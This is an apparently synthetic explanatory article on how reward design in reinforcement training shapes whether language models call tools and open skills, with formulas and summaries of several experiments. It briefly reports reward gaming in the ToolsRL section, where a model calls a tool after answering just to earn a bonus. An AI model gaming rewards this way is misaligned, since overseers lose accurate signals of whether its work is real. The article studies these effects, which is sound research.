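# How reinforcement training affects whether language models use the tools and skills they are given

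## Tools, skills and the ways a model can fail to use them

A language model only produces text. To let it look up today's prices, edit a file or follow a company's own procedure, developers connect it to software and give it tools and skills. A tool is a function that the software runs when the model requests it. The developer describes the tool to the model by name, purpose and arguments. A skill is a folder of instructions and files. The model at first sees only the skill's name and a short description, and reads the rest only if it opens the folder. The software that builds the prompt, runs the calls and returns the results is called the harness, and a model that works through a task by making repeated calls is called an agent. Agents sometimes don't use the tools and skills they have. How much of this results from training is a fairly new empirical question.

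A coding agent might be working on a website built with Next.js, a framework for web applications. Version 16 added features such as `'use cache'`, `connection()` and `forbidden()` that were not in the model's training data. The developer has installed a skill containing the documentation for that version, but the agent reads through the project, plans its changes and writes code the way older versions required, without ever opening the skill. In *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, a test by Vercel, the company that maintains Next.js, agents did not open such a skill in 56% of cases.

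An unopened skill wastes a capability the system already has, and its listing still takes up room in the prompt on every request. It also distorts testing, because a benchmark that gives an agent tools and records only the final score will understate what the model could have done with them.

### How a tool call works

Suppose a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the developer has supplied a function named `get_weather`. The harness sends the model the question and a definition of the function: its name, a sentence on what it does, and a schema listing its arguments, here a single location. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, these definitions go into the system message, the block of standing instructions before the conversation, in a syntax OpenAI has trained the model on. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows a similar template, which opens by telling the model that it has tools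 for answering the user's question, followed by the formatting rules, the definitions and the developer's own instructions.

To the model, a tool is a passage of text, and calling it means writing another passage. The model writes the function's name and the argument "Paris" in the format it has learned. The harness finds the call in the model's output (Anthropic's template mentions regular expressions, a standard way of matching patterns in text), runs the lookup, and sends the conversation back to the model with the result attached. The model can then make more calls, each handled the same way, until it writes its answer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything itself. The model also doesn't see the function's code, only its description and the results it returns.

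Under both companies' default setting, "auto", the model may call no function, one or several. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes when to expect its models to call a tool under this setting. They should call one when the request matches the tool's description and the answer isn't already in the conversation, and reply directly when stable knowledge is enough. Developers can also force a call. Anthropic's software does this by writing the beginning of the model's reply, so that the model can only continue with a call. Forcing removes the model's choice of whether to call, so only "auto" shows what it does with its tools when left to itself.

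### How a skill differs

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), which introduced the format, uses a skill for PDF files as an example. At the start of a session, the prompt contains the skill's name and description but not its contents. When a user wants a form filled in, the model issues a command to read the skill's main file, `SKILL.md`, which mentions a second file, `forms.md`, with instructions for forms. The model reads that too before starting on the user's document.

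This arrangement is meant to save space. *Adding skills support*, Agent Skills' guide for developers adding the format to their own harness, puts a listing at roughly 50 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The body of a skill can run to thousands of tokens, though Agent Skills recommends keeping it under 5,000. An agent with twenty skills uses space for all twenty listings but only for the bodies it opens.

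A model opens a skill with a tool call, either to the ordinary file reader or to a special function that takes the skill's name. It sees the whole definition of an ordinary tool before calling it, but only a sentence or two about a skill before deciding whether to open it. Most harnesses leave that decision to the model and do no keyword matching, although a user can usually open a skill directly by typing its name after a slash.

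Tools have lately become more like skills, in that the model may have to look for them before using them. Tool definitions can take up a lot of the prompt. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example in which 58 tools from five services use about 55,000 tokens before the conversation begins. Anthropic's solution is to keep most definitions out of the prompt and give the model a search function for finding them.

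Some skills go unopened because the harness omits or shortens their descriptions. In late 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allowed 15,000 characters by default for all skill descriptions combined. The blog post *Claude Code skills not triggering* (2025) reports that it left out whatever did not fit, without a warning, while its prompt told the model never to use a skill that wasn't listed. *Skill descriptions are truncated in initial agent context*, a thread on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes the same kind of silent failure. Anyone counting a model's failures therefore has to check first what the prompt contained.

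### Five steps that can fail

Using a tool or skill well takes five steps: noticing a need for help, deciding to look for it, choosing the right item, forming a valid call, and following what comes back. Published lists of errors tend to concentrate on the later steps. For example, six of the seven error types in ToolScan, a 2024 classification that *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises, describe a fault in a call the model made.

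A model may not notice that it needs a skill. *Imagine Before Acting* (2026) attributes some unused skills to subtasks that do not mention the capability they require, so nothing in them matches the skill's description. The problem may be worse because skills mostly help by guiding procedure. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared runs with and without skills and attributed 65.7% of the skill cases to "procedural anchoring", meaning that the skill kept the agent to a reliable sequence of actions, and only 4.5% to supplying knowledge. A model may notice a missing fact when it needs it, but it can start work without a good routine, so it probably has less to alert it that a skill would help.

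A model can recognise the right skill and still not open it. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, installed 1,000 irrelevant skills alongside the relevant ones. Three models picked 73.9% of the relevant skills when they only had to choose from the list, but opened just 27.4% when they also had to do the task. In one failed run, GLM-5 wrote that it would load three skills for a cruise-control problem and gave a reason for each, but opened only the first. In another failed run, MiniMax M2.5 planned a data visualisation step by step without mentioning skills, although its prompt had told it to consider them. As far as the trace shows, it had not noticed that it needed any.

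**Choosing.** *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) splits choosing a skill into finding candidates and deciding which to run. Models can confuse tools with similar names, such as Anthropic's example of `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Anthropic lists wrong selection and wrong arguments as the most common failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, however, reports that current models are comparatively good at picking a function in a single exchange and much worse at deciding whether to call one at all. The findings probably differ because Anthropic is writing about large collections of overlapping tools. Wrong calls are also easier to notice, because they leave an error in the logs and omitted calls do not.

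**Forming the call.** Format errors have become rare. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), arguments of the wrong type made up 1.12% of the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, while redundant calls made up 16.74%. A correctly formatted call can still have the wrong content. For example, if a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, a model may fill in New York and make the call. This step matters little for skills, since the only argument is usually a name or a file path.

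A model may call the right tool and then ignore the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) labels this failure "Result-Ignore" and counts it separately, because final accuracy alone may not distinguish it from never calling the tool. The link between use and success is even looser for skills. Jiang and colleagues found that opening the designated skill was neither sufficient nor necessary for success, since a related skill sometimes worked as well.

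### Misses and needless calls

A miss occurs when an available tool or skill would have helped but the model did not use it. Failing to notice, to look or to choose correctly all lead to a miss. The opposite error is a needless call, in which the model uses a tool or skill that the task did not need. The table gives invented counts for a model that attempts 100 tasks with one tool available.

| | Tool would help | Tool would not help | Total |
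|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls it | 30 | 10 (needless calls) | 40 |
| Model does not call it | 10 (misses) | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The model fails to call the tool on 10 of the 40 tasks where doing so would help (25%) and calls it needlessly on 10 of the other 60 (about 17%). Its invocation rate, the share of all tasks on which it calls the tool, is 40%.

Now replace it with a model that calls on every task. It has no misses at all and 60 needless calls, and anyone who looked only at the invocation rate, now 100%, might take it for the more reliable of the two. Or take a model that calls at random on 40% of tasks. On average it will miss 24 of the 40 and call needlessly on 24 of the 60, with the same invocation rate as the model in the table. In general, if *p* is the share of tasks on which the tool helps, *m* the miss rate on those tasks and *n* the rate of needless calls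 on the rest, then

$$\text{invocation rate} = p(1-m) + (1-p)\,n$$

The observed invocation rate alone cannot determine both *m* and *n*. It also depends on *p*. If 80% of the tasks call for the tool, the invocation rate of the model in the table rises from 40% to about 63%, although the model hasn't changed.

Some models call tools whatever the task. Soni gave 19 models tasks in fields such as finance, medicine and law. Some tasks required a tool because the answer was a value no model would guess, while control tasks offered the same tools but needed only a direct answer. Most models did not call the tools on the control tasks. The Llama 3.1 models, released by Meta in 2024, showed a pattern Soni calls "Always-Call", and the 70-billion-parameter version differed from Qwen2.5-72B, a model of about the same size, by 89 percentage points in accuracy on the control tasks.

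Needless calls waste time and tokens, and sometimes lead to a wrong answer. In *SkVM*'s (2026) tests, turning skills on lowered performance on 15% of tasks. Reducing either needless or missed calls also tends to increase the other. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) shows that controls that treat every request alike reduce needless calls but increase missed ones. Skill descriptions involve the same trade-off. According to Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, a description that is too broad triggers the skill on the wrong tasks, while one that is too narrow means the skill never triggers.

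A model's failure to use a tool counts as a miss only if the tool would have helped. Strictly, checking this requires comparing the same task with and without the tool, but benchmarks often rely on their designers' labels instead. When Liu and colleagues added 100 irrelevant skills, the share of skills labelled relevant that GLM-5 opened fell by 24.6 percentage points, but its success rate fell only from 57.3% to 56.1%. GLM-5 may have worked around the skills it missed, or it may not have needed them on those tasks, in which case some of the "misses" were sound decisions.

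### How developers train models to call

A model first learns from a large body of general text. In the training that follows, called post-training, it learns the format of a tool call and develops habits about when to make one. Anthropic publishes its own tool definitions for a few common jobs, such as running shell commands and editing files. It says it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful sessions with those exact definitions, and that Claude calls them more reliably than a developer's own equivalent. Either of the two main post-training methods can use sessions like these.

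Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example sessions, which are written by people or generated by another model. Training makes the model more likely to produce the same text, including the tool calls, so it learns the habits in the examples as well as the format. If every example contains a search, none of them show the model when to answer directly.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, usually several times. Each complete attempt, including all its tool calls, is called a rollout. A grader scores the rollouts, and training makes the actions in the higher-scoring ones more likely. The task distribution is the mix of tasks, tools and harnesses used in this training.

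An outcome reward is a score that depends only on whether the final result is right, for example whether the code passes its tests or the number matches the expected one. On the Next.js task, an agent would get the same score for working code whether it read the documentation, guessed the new syntax correctly, or opened six irrelevant skills along the way.

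## How reward changes the chance that a model calls a tool

Even an outcome reward can change how often a model calls a tool, because rollouts with a call may succeed more often than those without one. A short calculation shows how strong this effect is and when it disappears.

### One decision about one tool

Suppose a model faces one kind of task with one tool, and decides once whether to call it. It calls with probability $p$. (In this section $p$ is the chance of a call, not the share of tasks on which the tool helps.) The model succeeds with probability $q_1$ if it calls and $q_0$ if it doesn't. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. Each call costs $c$, which is zero under a pure outcome reward. The expected reward is

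$$J = p(q_1 - c) + (1-p)\,q_0$$

Training can't set $p$ directly. It adjusts the numbers inside the model, which produce a score $\theta$ for making the call, and the sigmoid function turns that score into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

A score of 0 gives a 50% chance of a call, and a score of about −4.6 gives 1%. Reinforcement learning moves $\theta$ in whichever direction raises $J$, by an amount proportional to the slope. Since the slope of $p$ in $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$,

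$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p\,(1-p)\,(q_1 - q_0 - c)$$

The last factor is the net value of a call, which is how much it raises the chance of success minus any penalty for making it. Calls become more common if this value is positive and less common if it is negative. The other two factors are how often the model calls the tool and how often it doesn't. Training compares the two, so both have to happen. Their product peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and drops to about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% or 99%. For a tool that has no penalty and raises success from 40% to 90%, the slope is 0.125 at $p$ = 50% and only 0.005 at $p$ = 1%.

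If the model always solves a task, with or without the tool, then $q_1 = q_0$, and the slope is zero for any $p$ as long as the reward doesn't penalize calls. Training on such tasks, even on thousands of them, does not push the model to call the tool more or less often. The same holds for tasks it always fails.

*ParaVT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a model that answers questions about long videos. The model first sees frames sampled evenly from the whole video, and can then call a tool to look closely at particular stretches. For many questions the first frames were enough, so calling brought no consistent advantage, and the number of calls fell almost to zero within seven training steps. The formula predicts no change in this case, so calling probably had some disadvantage as well. Malformed calls are a plausible cause, because the same kind of training also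 produced many of them. Part of the remedy was to vary the number of initial frames, so that the model could not reliably answer some questions without a closer look. In the formula, this lowers $q_0$ and makes the last factor positive.

A model can also fail to learn to use a helpful tool because it hardly ever tries it. If training follows the gradient in small steps, a model that starts at $p$ = 1% takes about 30 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 30%, and nearly 90% of that time is spent getting from 1% to 10%. A model that starts at exactly zero never learns to call the tool. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) builds on a general theorem that reinforcement learning with an automatic checker cannot find a sequence of outputs to which the starting model gives zero probability. Language models seldom give anything a probability of exactly zero, so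 the practical problem is slowness. When Yang and colleagues repeated their training on an older model with weaker tool habits, it made no calls, although the two models also differ in other ways.

The cost $c$ matters most for needless calls. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition by working out the best possible policy, which calls a tool only if the gain in correctness exceeds the cost. They point out that at zero cost, even a gain of 0.0001 makes calling the best choice. Training might take a very long time to reach that optimum, though, because the slope for such a gain is 5,000 times smaller than for a gain of 0.5. If a call distracts the model and lowers its success, outcome reward alone will discourage it. But if the gain is exactly zero, reward neither encourages nor discourages a free call, and the model keeps whatever habit it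 had. Free calls therefore explain why needless calling persists, but they don't by themselves explain why it grows during training, as Zeng and colleagues measured. For it to grow, training on tasks where the tool helps must also increase calling on tasks where it doesn't.

### Learning from groups of rollouts

The slope above averages over every rollout the model might produce, but training uses only a few. The most common way to use them is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers the same question several times (64 in the original paper). GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then applies the result, called the advantage, to every token of the answer. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely, including any that form a tool call.

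In the one-decision setting, let $f$ be the share of the group that called. Before the division, the group's push on $\theta$ works out as

$$f(1-f)\,(\bar R_{\text{call}} - \bar R_{\text{no call}})$$

where the two $\bar R$ terms are the average rewards with and without a call. This is the earlier slope with sample averages in place of probabilities. If no rollout in the group called, $f$ is zero and so is the push, even when some rollouts succeeded and others failed. Such a group may improve how the model works without the tool, but it carries no information about whether to call.

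With $G$ independent rollouts, the chance that a group contains both calls and non-calls is $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$.

| Chance of a call | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 30% | 94.2% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |

With 16 rollouts, a model that calls the tool 1% of the time produces a usable comparison between rollouts with and without the call in about 15% of groups, and one that calls it 30% of the time does so in over 99%. A model that calls it 99% of the time also produces a usable comparison in only about 15% of groups, because it rarely skips the call. A habit of always calling is therefore as hard to unlearn as a habit of never calling.

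Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive this expression for right and wrong answers. It also applies to a task that the model solves if and only if it calls the tool. They show that dividing by the standard deviation reduces the problem of rare successes. In large groups the push shrinks as $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so at $p$ = 1% it is about a fifth of its peak, while the plain slope is about a twenty-fifth of its own peak. The division can't help a group in which every reward is the same. Such groups are common. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that up to 80% of prompts in tool-calling training gave no signal, in many cases because every rollout earned full marks.

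### Why supervised examples often come first

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the bottleneck because it doesn't depend on the model trying the call. When an example contains a call, training raises $\log p$, whose slope in $\theta$ is $1-p$. At $p$ = 1%, this slope is 0.99, compared with 0.005 for reinforcement learning on a tool that adds 0.5 to success. The two methods optimise different quantities, so the ratio of 200 doesn't mean that supervised fine-tuning learns 200 times faster. But its slope is largest when $p$ is close to zero, where the reinforcement learning slope is also close to zero.

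Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove a more general version in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For any input, the reinforcement slope approaches zero as the standard deviation of the reward across the model's outputs approaches zero, even if those outputs are poor. In their experiments, the most promising fix was a brief phase of supervised training before reinforcement learning. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. The experiments used small, older models on text-generation tasks, so the 1% figure may not apply to agents. The slope should still vanish for agents, because this effect depends only on how the model turns scores into probabilities.

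Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, used supervised training followed by reinforcement learning to train a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They first built examples with calculator calls by correcting arithmetic mistakes in the original reasoning and inserting a call at each corrected step. If the answer was already right, they added a call to confirm it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers then raised both accuracy and effective use of the calculator. Even after the supervised phase, one of their methods discarded 60.7% of groups because the answers in each were all right or all wrong. A side effect of starting this way is that some calls in the examples are unnecessary, because they only confirm answers that were already correct.

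Too much supervised training brings the original difficulty back. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that at the worst point 85% of GRPO groups provided no training signal. For tool calls, supervised training should produce a model that calls the tool some of the time, so that reinforcement training can compare samples with and without calls. Developers can also raise $p$ by temporarily rewarding tool use itself. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used this method after rewarding accuracy alone left its model making about one call per sample.

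### When only some tasks need the tool

Real training mixes tasks that need a tool with tasks that don't. Suppose a call adds 0.5 to the expected reward, after any cost, on a share $w$ of tasks, and loses 0.05 on the rest. (Zeng and colleagues charged 0.05 per call in one of their experiments.) If the model can't tell the two kinds apart, it has a single score $\theta$ for all of them, and the slope is

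$$p(1-p)\,\bigl[0.5\,w - 0.05\,(1-w)\bigr]$$

The bracket is positive when $w$ exceeds $0.05/0.55$, or about 9%. Above that share, training pushes the model towards calling the tool on every task, and below it towards never calling. At $w$ = 10%, a fully trained model would call every time, and nine in ten calls would be needless. Needless calls can therefore increase even though each one loses reward, because the occasional useful call gains more than the needless ones lose in total.

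If the model can't tell which tasks need the tool, increasing the loss from needless calls won't make it selective. The size of the loss only determines whether the model learns to call the tool always or never. At $w$ = 20%, a loss of more than 0.125 per needless call would reverse the slope, but the model would then also stop calling the tool on tasks that need it.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the threshold less predictable. Lin and Xu tried adding a small bonus for calling a code tool early, and training became unstable. They traced this to groups in which every answer was correct. In such a group, subtracting the average removes the reward for correctness and leaves only the differences in the bonus, which the division then enlarges to the usual size of an advantage. A small penalty for calling the tool has the same effect. If 16 rollouts all succeed and four of them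 lose 0.05 for a call, GRPO gives those four an advantage of about −1.73 and the other twelve about +0.58. These advantages would be the same if the penalty were 0.001. In the mixture above, if the model always solves the tasks that don't need the tool and currently calls it half the time, the break-even share rises from 9% to roughly 65%.

A penalty meant to be mild could therefore suppress useful calls. To prevent this, Lin and Xu applied the bonus after the division and capped it so that it could never outweigh correctness. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which restores the 9% figure.

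### Learning to call on a cue

If the model can tell tasks apart by some feature of the prompt, such as the word "latest", it can learn one score for prompts with the word and another for prompts without it. The sign of each score's slope depends on the average value of a call among those prompts. Suppose 20 of every 100 tasks need the tool, and the word appears in 90% of those and in 10% of the rest.

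| | Need the tool | Don't need it | Average value of a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word present | 18 | 8 | +0.33 |
| Word absent | 2 | 72 | −0.04 |

Training pushes the model to call the tool when it sees the word and not otherwise. On the training tasks, reacting to the word looks like good judgement, because the model misses only 10% of the tasks that need the tool and makes needless calls on 10% of those that don't. If users phrase their requests differently, so that the word appears in only 20% of the tasks that need the tool, the same model's miss rate rises to 80%.

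The model might not learn a weaker cue. If the word appears in 60% of the tasks that need the tool, then 10% of the tasks without the word still need it. That is just above the 9% threshold, so training pushes the model to call the tool whether or not the word appears.

Ideally, a model would decide whether to call a tool based on its own sense of what it knows. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) cites a theory by Wang and colleagues that an agent should call a tool when, and only when, its own knowledge is insufficient. Reward favours this cue if the model has access to it and it predicts success better than the alternatives. But if a keyword predicts success equally well on the training tasks, the reward does not favour the model's sense of its own knowledge over the keyword. Wording does affect trained models. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes cases where the surrounding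 prompt makes a model inclined to call a tool, but the meaning of the request suppresses that tendency. Some models also open skills mainly when a prompt contains the right keywords.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats $q_0$ and $q_1$ as fixed, but training changes them too. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by splitting the benefit of calls into three factors: the share of tasks the model fails without the tool, the chance that it calls the tool on those tasks, and how often it succeeds after calling. The first factor shrinks as the model gets better at working without the tool, so calls can contribute less even if the model uses the tool more skilfully. Merely listing the tool in the prompt can also change the answer when the model never calls it. The paper separates out these cases, which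 the one-decision formula doesn't cover.

*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sigmoid for a choice that an agent makes repeatedly during a solution, whether to run the code written so far or keep reasoning. An ordinary language model has no separate switch for this choice. It runs the code by generating a token that competes with all the others, and after a single update that token's probability generally differs from what a separate switch would have given. The paper derives a correction that makes the two probabilities match.

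Reinforcement training can also lead a model to produce malformed calls. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes training runs in which the model increasingly confused the special tokens that mark a call, until its calls no longer worked. Training on supervised tool-use examples first made the runs steadier, which is a reason to start with such examples even when calls are not rare.

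When a model has several skills, the value of opening one also depends on whether the model picks the right skill and follows its instructions. If the right skill adds 0.5 to the success rate and the model opens one of ten at random, opening a skill adds 0.05 on average, assuming the wrong ones do no harm. If the model then ignores the instructions half the time, that falls to 0.025. A model that is bad at the later steps therefore gets little reward for the earlier ones, and training may leave it unlikely to open skills at all.

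Finally, $\theta$ is the score for one tool that was available throughout training. A real model computes its score from the prompt and the tool's description, so training on one tool can change how likely the model is to call another. The formula does not give the size or direction of that change.

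## Experiments in which training made models call tools and skills more

According to the calculation in the previous section, training should make calls more common when they help and the model already tries them fairly often. Several research groups have trained small open models under different rewards and counted the calls, so their results can be used to check both conditions.

### Rewarding only the final answer

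In Countdown, a player given the numbers 99, 11, 46 and 48 could reach the target 44 with (99 − 11) / (48 − 46). Xu and Wang first used supervised training on examples with calculator calls to train a base model, which they don't name. The resulting model made fewer than one call per rollout on average. They then trained it with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. The reward depended only on the final answer. Calls rose to about one per rollout, and accuracy on 1,024 new problems rose from 35.8% to 56.6%.

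The extra calls probably explain little of that gain. Xu and Wang gave a model without a calculator the same amount of reinforcement training, and its accuracy rose from 26.4% to 50.6%. The calculator therefore added 9.4 percentage points to accuracy before reinforcement training and 6.0 afterwards. Most of the improvement came from the model getting better at finding the right combination of numbers.

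Xu and Wang conclude that reinforcement encourages calls when they are useful. But the average number of calls could also rise because the model solves more problems, even if its tendency to call hasn't changed. Many of the supervised examples contain a call that confirms an answer already found, and the model kept this habit. On the problem above, it reasons that 88 / 2 = 44 and only then calls the calculator to check. Counting calls separately in rollouts that found a solution and rollouts that didn't would help to distinguish the two explanations.

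The training algorithm also mattered. When GRPO replaced RLOO, reward and calculator use both collapsed after roughly 30 steps. Xu and Wang attribute this to GRPO keeping groups with nearly identical rewards and dividing by their tiny standard deviation. DAPO, a variant that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, reached 66.0%. The tool and the type of reward were the same in all these runs, so any claim that reinforcement training raised or lowered tool use should also name the algorithm.

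### Rewarding tool use before answers

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* compares several rewards for training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The model could zoom in, rotate or flip the image, and draw lines or points on it. Training with a reward for accuracy alone left the model at about one tool call per sample. It often guessed the answer from the original image, and occasionally made a single zoom that hardly affected its answer.

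The paper's own method, ToolsRL, has two stages. The first rewards the model for using the tools correctly, for example by cropping to the object in question, turning a sideways page upright or drawing a line at the right height on a chart. The second instead rewards correct answers in the expected format, as in the accuracy-only run. In this stage the model made about three to five tool calls per sample, although it no longer received a reward for making them.

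A third version added a bonus for any correct answer that came with at least one tool call. This raised the number of calls only modestly, and the model often called a tool after writing its answer, which earned the bonus but could not improve the answer.

The scores show where the additional tool training helped.

| Test | Before training | Accuracy reward | Accuracy reward plus bonus | Two stages |
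|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or flipped documents | 50.2 | 62.6 | 71.1 | 77.3 |
| Shrunken infographics | 50.9 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 71.0 |
| Hard visual search | 28.4 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 46.5 |
| Single objects in 4K images | 83.8 | 92.2 | 84.3 | 91.2 |
| Tables | 66.2 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 70.2 |

The two-stage model gained most on documents that were sideways or reversed, where an obvious operation makes the text readable. On tables and on single objects in large images, it did slightly worse than the model trained on accuracy alone, so any extra calls it made there did not help.

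This also affects how to explain why the calls persisted. If the first stage made the model better at using its tools, calls would raise its success rate, and the accuracy reward would sustain them. But calls that make no difference to success would also persist if the reward doesn't penalize them. Both probably happened, on different kinds of questions.

The order of the rewards also mattered. When the researchers combined the tool reward and the accuracy reward in a single stage, the model scored 58.1 on rotated documents, below the 62.6 it reached with the accuracy reward alone. It often reasoned in text instead of using the tools. Training with the tool reward first avoided this, perhaps because the model could no longer earn its reward by answering without tools.

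Small changes to the first stage had large effects on calling:

- **Which documents the model sees.** With upright documents mixed in, the model learned to name the original image as the correct one without trying to turn it. Training only on rotated and flipped documents raised the score on such documents from 67.1 to 79.4 and cut the average number of calls from 6.98 to 4.26.
- **How strictly the reward treats near misses.** When a mark earned credit only if it fell within 10 pixels of the target, the model marked points 0.23 times per sample. Giving partial credit for closer marks raised this to 0.64. The strict reward had little to reinforce, since the model hardly ever hit the target by chance.
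- **How much a badly placed zoom costs.** Reducing the penalty for including irrelevant background raised calls from 2.13 to 3.20 per sample and accuracy on hard visual search from 42.9% to 46.3%.

The first change improved results with fewer calls and the third with more, so the number of calls is a poor target in itself.

Low tool use seems to be common among visual models of this kind. In the ToolsRL paper's comparison, five of six earlier systems averaged one call or fewer per sample during training. One of the five, Pixel Reasoner (2025), averaged 0.8 calls. It had a zoom tool, and its training combined supervised examples with reinforcement meant to encourage curiosity. The sixth system, Mini-o3, averaged 5.5 calls. The systems differ in their data as well as their rewards, so this comparison cannot show why most of them made so few calls.

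### When early calls fail

A model may avoid a tool because its calls keep going wrong. In *MENTOR*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) studied this by training Qwen models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with tools that run Python code. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model called tools more often than a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family but solved fewer problems. It relied on simpler or redundant functions, and its calls often failed to run.

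Rewarding only correct answers then made the small model call tools less. The opposite happened in Countdown, but the same formula can explain both results. Xu and Wang's model had learned the call format from examples and used a calculator that needed only an arithmetic expression. A model that often writes broken code gets much less from a call, and if failed calls also distract it, the net value may be negative. Trying the tool more often would not fix this, because the model would learn from those attempts that calling doesn't help.

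MENTOR adds two rewards to the one for a correct answer. The validity reward is 1 if every call in the rollout runs without an error and 0 otherwise. The alignment reward is 1 if the student model uses the same set of tools, in any order, that its teacher, a large model, used on that problem. Choi and colleagues tested several combinations of these rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Tool use during training | Average maths score |
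|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Drifted down | 25.94 |
| Correct answer + validity | Drifted down | 26.71 |
| Alignment + validity | Rose | 24.63 |
| All three | Rose steadily to a high level | 27.95 |

The validity reward cut the rate of invalid calls to near zero, but on its own it did not stop the decline in tool use. As the formula is written, a rollout with no calls also earns the full validity reward, since none of its calls failed. A developer who looked only at the error rate would have seen a large improvement and missed the decline in tool use.

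The alignment reward restored tool use. It depends on which tools a stronger model, the teacher, used on the same problem, unlike a flat bonus for calling tools. If the teacher used none, the student earns the reward by also using none. The method therefore gives the student some guidance about when to call tools, but that guidance is only as good as the teacher's judgement. Choi and colleagues kept only the teacher's correct solutions, but a correct solution can still contain unnecessary calls.

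In the third row of the table, the model trained without a reward for correct answers adopted the tools but scored lower than the model that was using them less and less. Even the full combination, which changed calling habits a lot, improved the maths score by only two points over the reward for correct answers alone.

Choi and colleagues also tried a stricter reward for following the teacher's sequence of calls. This quickly increased tool use, but the total number of invalid calls kept growing. Their explanation is that a small model cannot reliably reproduce a larger model's exact sequence and does better when it can reach the answer another way.

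### Choosing between search and code

With more than one tool, a model also has to learn which one suits the task. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with a search engine and a Python interpreter. The method, TAPO, allowed up to four calls per rollout. The reward depended on the format and the correctness of the answer, with a penalty for excessive length and no bonus for calling either tool.

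The questions were factual, mathematical, or a mix of both, such as finding the average price of Apple's shares in December 2020. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model used only search on the factual questions, only code on the mathematical ones, and both tools on the mixed ones.

This pattern fits what each tool was worth. Wu and colleagues compared the full 3-billion-parameter model with versions that lacked one of the tools:

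| Version | Facts | Mathematics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tools | 46.9% | 60.5% | 46.4% |
| No search | 14.4% | 62.7% | 13.8% |
| No code | 46.1% | 42.8% | 36.0% |

Search raised scores by 32.5 percentage points on factual questions and slightly lowered them on mathematics. Code raised scores by 17.7 points on mathematics and barely changed them on factual questions. If a model can tell the two kinds of question apart, rewarding correct answers should therefore teach it to use each tool where it helps, which is where the larger model ended up using it.

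The types of question were easy to tell apart. Some of the mathematics problems required squaring 34.31096597945637 or adding several long decimals, and looked nothing like a question about history. The result is good evidence that answer rewards can teach a model to match a tool to a type of question. It is weaker evidence that the model learned to judge whether it needed a tool at all, because the average number of calls per dataset doesn't show which individual questions the model could have answered without one.

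Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the mixed questions from 41.4% to 68.7% with both tools available. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the untrained model did worse with tools (58.3%) than without them (62.5%), while the trained model reached 92.2%. So a tool that brings no benefit at first can become worth using if training improves how the model uses it before the model stops calling it. Better reasoning may explain part of the gain in accuracy, as it did in Countdown.

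Wu and colleagues also measured entropy, which indicates how varied a model's outputs are. It fell from about 1.6 to 0.2 during training, compared with around 0.6 in ordinary training with DAPO, the algorithm they adapted. If the model's decisions about whether to call became equally uniform, more training of the same kind could do little to change them.

### Learning from 64 hard tasks

Longer tasks make it harder to connect a call with its result. An agent that looks up the wrong booking in its second step may not fail until its twentieth. The Agents-A1 Team (2026) addressed this problem in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*, which describes a 35-billion-parameter agent built at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. As part of this work, the team trained a specialist model for tool calling, first on example sessions and then by reinforcement on only 64 tasks.

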